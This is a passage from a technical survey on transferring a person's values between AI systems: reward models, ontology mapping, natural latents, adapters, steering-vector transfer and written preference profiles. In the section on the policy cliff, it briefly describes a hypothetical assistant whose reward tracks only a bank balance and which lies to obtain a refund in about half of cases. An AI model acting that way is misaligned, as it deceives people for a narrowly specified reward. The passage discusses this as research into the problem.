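In the example, that minimum is about 14 times longer for the second policy, other things being equal. Two further theorems show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, and that one reward model can be better for one group of policies while another is better for a different group. Both proofs use a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer.

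In their experiments, another reward model served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure progress without asking people. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, after putting all scores on the same scale. The variance in reward at the start of training had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate model with deliberately small gaps between its scores. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

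Reward models trained on the policy's own answers had about twice the variance of the one trained only on answers from elsewhere (0.63 against 0.31). As with the running cheetah, a reward model works best for the agent that supplied its data. The researchers also tried four public reward models on several policies from the Pythia and Llama families, and the most effective one depended on the policy. The model with the highest variance was never a good choice. Its own scores rose fastest, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to keep up.

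Slow training is a milder failure than a false peak, because the stored model still describes the person's values correctly. The receiving system learns too little from it in the time available.

Small gaps between scores cause a different problem if the agent does train to the end. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) starts from the fact that a small change in a reward changes the best achievable returns only slightly, by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in any single reward. But if two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch the optimal policy entirely from one to the other.

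Such a switch barely affects the person if the stored reward includes everything they care about, but it can harm them if the reward leaves something out. For example, the assistant that could get a refund honestly or by inventing a story had a reward that recorded only the bank balance. If two systems trained assistants on copies of that reward, and one copy was slightly rounded, one assistant could end up honest and the other dishonest.

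Xu proves that an entropy bonus removes the jump. If entropy has a weight of 0.1 and the two methods' rewards differ by 0.001, the assistant chooses the slightly better method 50.25% of the time, and a small change in the reward barely changes that figure. This makes the behaviour stable, but the assistant lies in about half of all cases.

### Values that come from the starting model

Rebuilding the reward model from the person's answers, as Malik and colleagues suggest, lets the receiving system match the reward model to its own policy, but does not guarantee the same values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest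 thing ever.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". The new study found this pattern across 54 versions of the question, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships higher. The original language models differed in the same way before they were turned into reward models.

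To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed the gap, but a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many comparisons.

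This is a form of reward ambiguity that depends on the receiving system. The comparisons leave many scores undetermined, and those scores depend on the starting model. Two systems that rebuild a person's reward model from the same answers will therefore agree on the questions the person answered but may disagree on others.

At ten seconds per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 278 hours. A model of an individual will nearly always rest on far fewer, so it would presumably keep more of the starting model's leanings than the models in the study did. The evidence mostly concerns one-word answers and a few families of models, and nobody in the study measured what a trained chatbot then did differently. But the difference did not shrink in larger language models, and across the Llama and Gemma families it mostly grew with size.

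### Ranking options or optimising a score

A stored reward model is much safer to use for choosing among existing options than as a training target. Razin and colleagues prove that in best-of-N sampling a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, whatever its variance. This method uses only the order of the scores, so small gaps between them don't matter.

Errors in the reward model also do less damage when it only chooses among a policy's answers than when it trains the policy. Suppose it gives an absurdly high score to one kind of answer that the policy writes once in a million tries. Among 16 candidates, such an answer will turn up about once in 62,500 questions. Training can make it the policy's usual answer, because each high score makes the policy more likely to write it again. A test on ordinary answers would almost certainly miss the error, which is one reason why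 accuracy on such a test predicts the results of training less well than the results of choosing.

Reward models may also be least reliable on the high-scoring answers that training steadily moves a policy towards. McKinney and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model became worse at predicting people's preferences as the scores of the answers it compared rose.

Ranking differs from optimising only in degree. Choosing the best of a million answers would usually select the absurd one, so ranking enough options amounts to optimising. Ranking also doesn't protect against an error that is common among the options, such as Robometer's errors with drawers.

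The source of the options also matters. Suppose a shopping assistant ranks products using a stored model of a person's taste, but never trains on it. If sellers can test descriptions and see which ones the assistant recommends, they can search for wording that scores well, and the assistant will receive options that exploit the model's mistakes.

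## Whether two systems share the concepts that values refer to

The theorems on reward transfer assume that both systems describe the world with the same states, but real systems often don't. Suppose the source system has a single state, "in a lift", and has learned that a person assigns −5 to entering it. The receiving system instead has separate states for a glass lift, a windowless goods lift and an open platform that carries wheelchairs up a few steps. Someone who hates enclosed spaces would mind the goods lift most and the platform hardly at all, but the stored −5 doesn't determine which of the three states it applies to.

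### Translating between two models of the world

A similar problem arises when a single agent replaces its model of the world, or ontology, with a better one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). For example, an agent may aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

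De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model back into the old one. A mapping $\phi$ gives each new state a probability of counting as each old state, and the new state's reward is the average of the old rewards:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,R_{\text{old}}(s').$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a mapping $\psi$ in the other direction and looks for the pair that lets each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new tables of transition probabilities for action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the tables of what the agent observes in each state. The search minimises

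$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ measures how badly one set of predictions approximates another. The first term, for example, translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of the action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. (The last two terms follow the paper's description, because its printed formula has an extra factor in each.)

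De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and discovers that there are five. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of the search. It also shows the rewards for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end and for another possible goal, standing on the second square.

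| New square | Counts as old square | Reward if the goal was the right end | Reward if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal walks to the right end, as most people would expect. The stored reward could have been for reaching the right end or for being three steps from the left end, which were the same square in the old corridor but are different squares in the new one. The mapping places the reward at the right end because the agent can see the ends, and matching what it sees in the two models improves the fit. The result doesn't depend on whether the person cared about the end or the distance.

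The middle square is also a problem. It has no counterpart in the old corridor, so if the goal was the second square, the middle square gets half that square's reward, although a person might find it just as good as the goal, or useless. The search also found several solutions depending on where it started, and its formula weights errors about movement and sight equally without a stated reason. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

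### Values that refer to things in a person's own model

De Blanc starts from a world model that programmers wrote and can read. But a person's values refer to things in that person's own model of the world, which no system can read directly. John Wentworth calls the difficulty of finding what those things correspond to *The Pointers Problem*.

Suppose a shopper pays more for eggs from hens that live well. The shopper never sees the hens and infers their welfare from the box. A source system that records only products and labels may assign extra value to a free-range label. If a receiving system then finds a farm that meets the label's requirements but treats its hens badly, it will assign the same extra value to those eggs. The shopper wants the hens to actually live well, but their purchases depend only on what they believe about the hens.

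Comparisons have the same weakness. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible step, but their result assumes that the person notices whatever matters to them in each fragment. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. Some worlds include a mass killing, but it appears in the pictures only if the news covered it. The person ranks the worlds with news coverage low and misses the killings in the others. The system may conclude that the person objects to the coverage.

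In harder cases, nothing in the world corresponds to what the person values. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A receiving system can plan with the person's model, which makes bad predictions, or with its own more accurate model, which has no ghosts to value. A mapping like de Blanc's would still assign a number to every state, but a person who stopped believing in ghosts might drop the value or transfer it to honouring the memory of the dead. That choice is part of their values, and the stored reward doesn't record it.

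### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The main reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners in the same world tend to arrive at the same useful concepts. Wentworth argues, for example, that because examining one tree gives information about others, even an alien with a very different model of the world would have a reason to notice the pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable has to account for everything the observations have in common. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

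$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

The first condition, mediation, is that once $\Lambda$ is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. If both hold, Bob's variable determines Alice's, whatever variable Bob uses, because $\Lambda$ is information the two observations share and Bob's variable must contain everything they share. Without redundancy this isn't guaranteed, since Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, and $X_1$ would not be enough to recover $\Lambda$.

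One example that nearly meets the conditions is whether a lift is slow. Either Monday's or Tuesday's journey times are enough to tell, and once we know the lift is slow or not, Monday's times add little to a prediction of Tuesday's. Temperature meets the conditions for separate parts of a gas at equilibrium, which suggests an answer to de Blanc's example. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about those parts, it must contain enough information to recover the temperature. The theorem also allows for small departures from the conditions, which matters because most interesting concepts meet them only approximately.

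Many things that people value don't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose someone treasures a ring because their grandmother wore it, and a jeweller has an identical one. No photograph of either ring shows which is which, so the redundancy condition fails for any set of photographs. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and a receiving system would still have to find it without access to the person's variables.

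Wentworth and Lorell cite several pieces of evidence that concepts converge in practice. They note that children learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks contain structure people can interpret. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that AI models converge on one shared representation of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text.

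Part of the evidence for that hypothesis has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common, because larger models represent each input with more numbers and have more layers from which to pick the best match. When they corrected for chance by shuffling the pairing of inputs and recalculating the scores, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly find that the evidence for the hypothesis, which is overlap between neighbours, shows a much weaker form of agreement than the hypothesis asserts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical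 objection that agreement between models may reflect shared spurious correlations and not a shared reality.

If two systems agree on which concepts are similar, that would help the receiving system guess that someone who dislikes lifts may also dislike cable cars. This agreement would not determine how much the person dislikes each, and a full ranking of policies depends on the relative strength of those dislikes.

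### Vectors and adapters tied to one model

Some assistants store what they learn about a user as numbers that have meaning only in relation to one AI model. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It extracts notes from conversations, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". An embedding model turns the message behind each note into 4,096 numbers, which the system compresses to a vector of 256. The user also has a vector of 256 numbers in the same space. When a question arrives, the system scores each note by adding its relevance to the product of the note's vector and the user's, then puts the highest-scoring notes into the chatbot's prompt. The system moves the user's vector towards the notes it used if the user's next message contains words such as "thanks", and away from them if it contains words such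 as "redo".

If the vectors had two numbers instead of 256, a user's vector might be (2, 0), the note about algebra (1, 0) and a note about using Python (0, 1). The algebra note would then get a bonus of 2 and the Python note a bonus of 0. A different embedding model might swap the two notes' vectors, and the same user vector would then favour Python. Even with the same embedding model, the 256 axes depend on which notes the system used to calculate them.

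An adapter stores a user's preferences as changes to the language model. The common kind, LoRA, keeps a table of the model's weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, so the layer uses $W+BA$. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to adapters on a phone when the manufacturer updates the language model. They trained an adapter for each of 19 people who had tagged films in their own way, choosing from 15 tags such as "dark comedy".

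One update kept the model's structure and changed only its weights. The old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the updated model got wrong 23% of the questions the old one had answered correctly. Other updates changed the number and type of layers, so the old adapters could not load. Without them, accuracy fell by 12 to 15 percentage points on two of these updates.

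*Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts an adapter for another model by aligning the two models' weights, without any data, and reports strong results across the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families. Chen and colleagues tried a different published method for mapping weights, which performed poorly. Their own method transfers the old model's behaviour. The old model, with its adapter, assigns a probability to each tag for film descriptions stored on the phone. The phone then removes the old model from memory and trains an adapter for the new model to give the same probabilities. This kept accuracy at its earlier level and came within 1.7 points of training on the person's actual tags. The largest measured update took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the phone's battery.

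The method works because both models use the same tags, so nothing inside the models has to match. The phone must still have the old model and its adapter during the update, and the new adapter copies the old one's mistakes along with the person's taste.

### Mapping one model's internal space onto another's

A language model calculates a list of several thousand numbers, called its internal state, for each piece of text. Researchers have found that a single direction in the space of possible states often corresponds to a concept, such as positive sentiment. They can use the direction as a probe to score how strongly the concept is present in a text, or add it to the internal state to steer what the model writes.

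To carry a direction from model A to model B, researchers give both models the same texts and fit a formula that predicts B's state from A's:

$$h_B\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A+b.$$

A steering direction $\delta$ in A becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in B. A probe $w$ becomes $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w$, which uses the map from B to A because the transferred probe is applied to B's state to recover the score A would have given. Suppose each state has two numbers, and B's first number is always twice A's while the second is the same. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The user vector in the notes system scores things, so it would have to be transferred as a probe.

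Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested transferred directions for both probing and steering on three models from different families, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They fitted the maps between models on neutral sentences. In all twelve cases, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probe had. A transferred steering direction had 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own, a smaller share than the probe kept in eleven of the twelve cases. A stored direction is therefore more likely to work after transfer for scoring options than for steering a model's behaviour.

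Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found that success depends mainly on the texts used to fit the map. They tested 11 models in all 110 ordered pairs. They measured one direction, which scores candidate answers by correctness, on two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA. For this direction, the table gives the improvement from the transferred direction as a share of the receiving model's own improvement. A negative figure means the model did worse with the transferred direction than with none. For sentiment, the table gives accuracy on reviews, where guessing scores 50%.

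| Texts used to fit the map | Correctness (ARC) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and texts like those in the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| None (the receiving model's own direction) | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

The map fitted on ordinary questions did badly on ARC, even though those questions included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions without answers.

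Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score $c$, which is 1 if the texts vary a great deal along the direction in question and 0 if they don't vary along it at all. If the two models' states correspond linearly on the relevant texts, then the angle $\theta$ between the transferred direction and the receiving model's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the direction and the two models. With $\kappa=1$, a coverage of 0.95 limits the angle to about 18 degrees, while 0.58, the figure for ARC with ordinary questions, allows about 54. The same limitation appeared when a system learned a reward in several environments, none of which had an escalator. A map fitted on general text may likewise have little information about the things a particular person cares about, and choosing better texts requires knowing what those things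 are.

If the person's original answers are available, using them to build a new direction in the receiving model can work better than transferring the old one. With 200 labelled ARC questions, a direction built in the receiving model achieved 109% of the reference improvement, compared with 88% for a transferred one. However, a sentiment direction transferred using 10 unlabelled film reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

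A simpler map, a rotation that keeps all lengths and angles, can be enough between language models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) gave each word the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, then looked for a rotation that carries one model's word directions onto another's. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words worked for 300 others, and reproduced the pattern of side effects on other words 92% as well as the best linear map did. They also took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model and rotated it into a model that describes images. When they added it to a photo of a dog, the second model described an elephant.

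Transfer was much weaker when the two models had less training in common. Between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text, rotated directions had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Language models learn from much the same human writing, so success between them gives little reason to expect transfer to work as well between a language model and, say, a household robot with its own map of rooms and objects. It is even weaker evidence about the concepts in a person's head, because no one can record a person's internal states in this way.

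Earlier results on steering were mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had similar effects in most cases. But high success rates can be misleading without a comparison. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal (2026) in which transferred directions succeeded 71.0% of the time across 20 pairs of models, compared with 68.0% for the receiving models' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the transferred directions was not statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues cite another study in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as transferred ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' own tests, random directions had almost no useful effect, which makes their results more convincing.

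All of these experiments moved concepts that most users of a language share, such as truth, sentiment or "elephant". None moved a vector that described one person.

### A preference vector that personas share

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a language model's internal state that concerns the model's own preferences. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, much as a Bradley-Terry model would, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal state. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured scores. The researchers could also control the model's choice by adding the probe's direction to its internal state as it processed the text of one task and subtracting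 it for the other. This raised the chance that the model picked the first task to about 99%, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%.

The model was then told to play other characters, or personas, including an evil one whose preferences had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. The probe's correlation with the evil persona's choices was +0.24, whereas a probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes should have had a correlation close to −0.15. Across six personas, steering with the assistant's direction moved the chance of picking a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. So the personas share some of the structure the model uses to represent its preferences.

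This sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. On a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices, but steering with it did not work. When that model was trained, rather than prompted, to be a sadistic character, the probe did not transfer between the character and the default assistant in either direction.

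The result is also not evidence of transfer between models, because all the prompted personas run on the same weights. Their internal states use the same coordinates, so the researchers needed no map between them. Using the vector in another model would raise the same problems as using any other direction.

The vector measures how much the model's current persona likes something, while the prompt specifies what that persona likes. The same vector gives high scores to harmless tasks when the model plays the assistant and to harmful tasks when it plays the evil persona. If the prompt says that the model adores cheese, tasks about cheese score higher. Even a perfect copy of the vector in another model would therefore contain nothing about a particular human user's values, which would still have to reach that model some other way, such as through a written description.

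## Written descriptions of a person's values, read by different models

A source system could store the sentence "hates enclosed spaces, including most lifts" instead of a reward of −5 for entering a lift. If the receiving system distinguishes a windowless goods lift from an open wheelchair platform, its language model can infer from ordinary word meanings that the person would mind the goods lift far more. The receiving system doesn't need access to the source system's weights or a map between the two models' internal states. The person can also read the sentence and correct it.

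But the sentence doesn't quantify the dislike. If the person has to choose between the goods lift and a forty-minute climb, a system with a reward function can add up the rewards for each option and compare the totals. A system with only the sentence has to estimate how strong the dislike is, and two systems may estimate it differently.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, argue that text is still the best way to carry a person's preferences between systems. A music service can't use a film service's vectors or adapters as they stand, but any language model can use a paragraph of prose without further training, and a system can revise the paragraph as the person makes new choices. Their experiments partly show whether different models draw the same conclusions from the same paragraph.

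### How a system writes and tests a profile

The usual test uses two models, a writer and a reader. The writer receives a history of someone's choices and produces a summary. The reader receives the summary and a new choice, and predicts which option the person took.

Liu, Guan and colleagues trained AlignXplore+, a version of the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B, to summarize a person's values from a history of their choices. Each item in the history consists of a context (such as a forum post), the option the person chose and an option they rejected. AlignXplore+ can also update an old summary with only the latest choices, without processing the whole history again.

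Training had two stages:

1. *Imitation.* A larger model wrote several summaries of each history, each meant to explain a different later choice. It had the options for that choice but not the answer. The researchers discarded summaries that led to a wrong prediction, had the model merge the rest, and kept the merged version if it predicted at least 80% of the choices they checked. AlignXplore+ learned to imitate about 540,000 such examples.
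2. *Reinforcement learning.* On about 112,000 examples, AlignXplore+ wrote its own summaries. Its reward was the probability that a reader then gave to the person's actual choice.

In the second stage, an early summary also earned credit for the later summaries that built on it:

$$R(P_{\text{early}})=r(P_{\text{early}})+\gamma\cdot\text{average of }r(P_{\text{later}}),$$

where $r$ is the reader's probability for the actual choice and $\gamma$ sets how much later usefulness counts. This favours summaries that are a good basis for updates. The reward depends only on prediction, so a false description of someone would also earn it if it happened to help the reader.

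On nine benchmarks, three of them from one dataset, the default reader averaged 75.1% with summaries from AlignXplore+ and 59.0% with the raw histories. Summaries from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, without the special training, produced most of this gain, raising the average to 72.1%. Summaries from DeepSeek-R1, a model more than 80 times larger, raised it to 73.6%. When AlignXplore+ wrote a summary from the first half of each history and then updated it with the second half, the average was 73.2%.

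### The same summaries with other readers

Liu, Guan and colleagues also gave the AlignXplore+ summaries to two other readers, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each table cell shows a reader's accuracy with the raw history, then with the summary. In most of these tasks the reader picks one of two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

| What the reader predicts | Qwen3-8B (default) | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
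|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MIND) | 63.0 → 71.4 | 52.6 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 73.4 |
| Books (Amazon) | 84.1 → 86.4 | 67.8 → 86.3 | 89.0 → 87.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 88.6 → 75.8 | 91.3 → 74.0 | 85.3 → 77.8 |
| Replies to forum posts (AlignX) | 59.6 → 75.0 | 53.0 → 73.9 | 68.5 → 69.9 |
| Chatbot answers that differ in style | 42.3 → 86.3 | 40.2 → 73.7 | 83.7 → 83.2 |
| Chatbot answers that differ in expertise | 38.3 → 82.5 | 51.3 → 74.3 | 84.5 → 79.8 |
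| Chatbot answers that differ in informativeness | 46.8 → 78.1 | 50.8 → 68.8 | 79.4 → 74.3 |
| Replies in long dialogues (PersonaMem) | 61.4 → 58.1 | 40.8 → 60.2 | 21.9 → 65.6 |

All three reader models predicted film choices better from the raw history than from a summary, probably because the summary drops useful detail. A language model can infer directors, decades and sequels from a list of film titles. One AlignXplore+ summary reduces such a list to a taste for popular action, thriller, comedy, science fiction and adventure films.

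On style, the default reader scored 42.3% with the raw history, worse than a coin toss, and 86.3% with the summary. The summary was written from the history alone, so it couldn't have contained more about the person, and the default reader was failing to use the history. GPT-OSS-20B scored 83.7% with the same history, and the summary did not improve on that. A summary mainly helps readers that can't draw the conclusions themselves. With GPT-OSS-20B, the raw history beat the summary on five of the eight benchmarks, which suggests that a capable receiving system would often do better with the person's record than with a profile made from it.

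On the forum replies, accuracy with the AlignXplore+ summaries fell from 75.0% with the default reader to 73.9% and 69.9% with the other two, so most of their benefit transferred. Summaries sometimes worked poorly even when the same model wrote and read them. GPT-OSS-20B predicted forum replies with 47.4% accuracy from its own summaries, compared with 68.5% from the raw history.

Accuracy also depends on whether the history includes the options a person rejected. When it listed only what people chose, accuracy on the forum replies fell from 75.0% to 63.8%. Many services have only records of choices, such as lists of clicks or likes.

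### From one kind of task to another

A portable profile should also work for tasks unlike those it came from. With AlignXplore+ summaries of forum discussions, the reader predicted news choices correctly 74.9% of the time, but with summaries of news choices it predicted forum replies correctly only 51.1% of the time, barely above chance. Liu, Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since a click on a headline gives much less information than a preference between two comments.

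But no person in this test did both tasks. The researchers used an embedding model to find 1,000 pairs of people with similar histories, one from each dataset, and predicted one person's choices from the other's summary. The 74.9% therefore measures how well a profile predicts the choices of a similar stranger. It is higher than the 71.4% that the same system scored on news when the summary came from the person's own news choices. The two figures come from different test cases, and the forum data may be richer. Still, one would expect this result if the profiles mostly captured what similar people have in common.

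### How much predictive information a profile keeps

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information a written profile of a person's values loses compared with the ratings it is based on. The ratings covered questions such as whether a chatbot's reply is toxic or whether an action is moral. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the writer, turned some of a person's ratings into a short list of values. A smaller model, the reader, then predicted that person's other ratings. The researchers trained a separate reader for each type of input (raw examples, the profile, demographics, or no information about the person) and tested all of them on people who were not in the training data.

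They score each reader by its loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the person's actual rating. The share of information that the profile keeps is

$$\frac{\text{loss with nothing}-\text{loss with the profile}}{\text{loss with nothing}-\text{loss with raw examples}}.$$

Suppose a reader gives the actual rating a probability of 50% with no information about the person, 60% with raw examples and 57% with the profile. The profile then keeps $\ln(57/50)/\ln(60/50)$, or about 72%, of the gain in log probability that the examples provide. In the experiments, profiles kept more than 70% on each of the four largest datasets. Demographic details usually helped little, even when combined. The exception was a survey of opinions in the United States, where demographics beat the profiles because political affiliation was so predictive.

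*A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) found the same order in smaller comparisons of 200 users each. Profiles predicted ratings better than no history did, but less well than the records they came from. The audit also recommends a control that keeps a person's ratings but shuffles which item each belongs to. If a reader predicts as well from the shuffled history, it has learned only how generously the person rates, and nothing about their tastes.

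A writer and a reader trained together could also score well by using words in ways that no other model would understand. Sorensen and colleagues guarded against this by training only the reader, and they checked the result by giving another model two profiles and two sets of predictions to match. For example, one profile puts the collective good first and the other individual liberty, and refusing a vaccine is labeled moral in one set of predictions and immoral in the other. The model matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. These were easy cases, because the researchers had picked profiles whose predictions differed most, but the results do show that the reader was using the words in their ordinary sense.

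Some of this evidence is not about individuals. In one of the four large datasets, each "person" is a single value, right or duty rather than a human rater. In two others, sorting people into eight groups and giving each group one profile predicted ratings about as well as giving each person their own profile.

Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, in which case the writer may pick one arbitrarily. This is another example of reward ambiguity. Someone who rates a crude joke as acceptable may value free expression or may just have found it funny. Both descriptions fit the rating, but they predict different ratings for a crude remark that isn't funny.

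### Auditing a profile one preference at a time

A predictive score doesn't show which preferences a profile is missing. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, used an audit that does. Their benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, consists of invented people, and each question comes with the preference that determines the right answer. A judge model looks for that preference in the profile and gives it one of four labels. If the person likes Gregorian chant, for instance, the labels might apply as follows:

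| Label | What the profile contains |
|---|---|
| Exact or specific | "Likes Gregorian chant" |
| Generalised | "Enjoys choral music" |
| Missing | Nothing about music |
| Contradicted | "Dislikes church music" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the profiles from each person's full chat history. The profiles contained only 34.0% of the preferences that the questions depended on, even though the audit counts a preference as present when the profile states it only in general terms. A general statement such as "enjoys choral music" would not help a reader choose between a recording of chant and one of a gospel choir.

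The researchers then had a model rewrite each profile for a particular task, such as personal email, and repeated the audit. When the first profile contained the preference, the rewritten one kept it in 83.3% of cases, left it out in 15.3% and contradicted it in 1.4%. In a separate check, the original profiles supported 97.5% of the statements in the rewritten ones. So rewriting added little that was false, and most of the loss had occurred earlier, when the writer first turned the history into a profile.

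Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that the missing preferences are what limits performance, but their other results suggest that models also have trouble using what they read. In one test, they replaced the written profile with the structured record that the benchmark's creators had used to generate the person's preferences, conversations and answers. Qwen3-8B still answered only 32.9% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 32.5% with the written profiles and 25% for guessing.

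In one of their cases, a reader misuses an accurate profile of a church historian of Japanese descent who sings in a parish choir and loves Bach. When she asks for something calming to listen to, the reader recommends Japanese flute and zither music. The right answer is a Bach harpsichord suite or Gregorian chant, which the reader chooses when given a rewritten profile, about half as long, that puts her academic and musical interests under clear headings.

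Audits of this kind use invented people because they need a known answer to check against. *MemAudit* (2026) tests whether a synthetic user's hidden traits can be recovered from an agent's memory, and notes that it may be unclear whether a low score is due to the memory, the step that extracts the traits from it, or the judge.

A real person could do some of this checking, which is one of the main arguments for text. The AlignXplore+ paper includes a case with errors that the person would probably notice. The person's history is a series of choices between comments on American politics. The ordinary Qwen3-8B listed gun control among the topics the person seeks out, although they had rejected the only comment about it. An earlier version of AlignXplore described the person as rejecting humour, which Liu, Guan and colleagues call an overgeneralisation because the person had chosen a joke about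 a misprinted date. The AlignXplore+ summary makes the same mistake, describing someone who "consistently rejects items involving humor".

### When models disagree about the same person

If a profile is to move between systems, different models should draw similar conclusions from the same evidence, but they often don't. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models the same three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for personalised texts, such as a gift suggestion or a description of the person's flat. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person went beyond what the facts supported. For example, given a software engineer who climbs and owns a cat, a model might add that the person has a minimalist flat and likes indie rock. The rate was 27% for gift suggestions and 58% for flat descriptions, which required more invention.

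When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A source system might therefore produce a much more reliable profile by asking for supported inferences than by saving what a chatbot assumed while writing something else. In a pilot with two invented people, the models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. One model ended with an average of 15 inferred attributes and another with 125. The prompt inflated the totals by telling the models to keep earlier attributes, but it was the same for every model.

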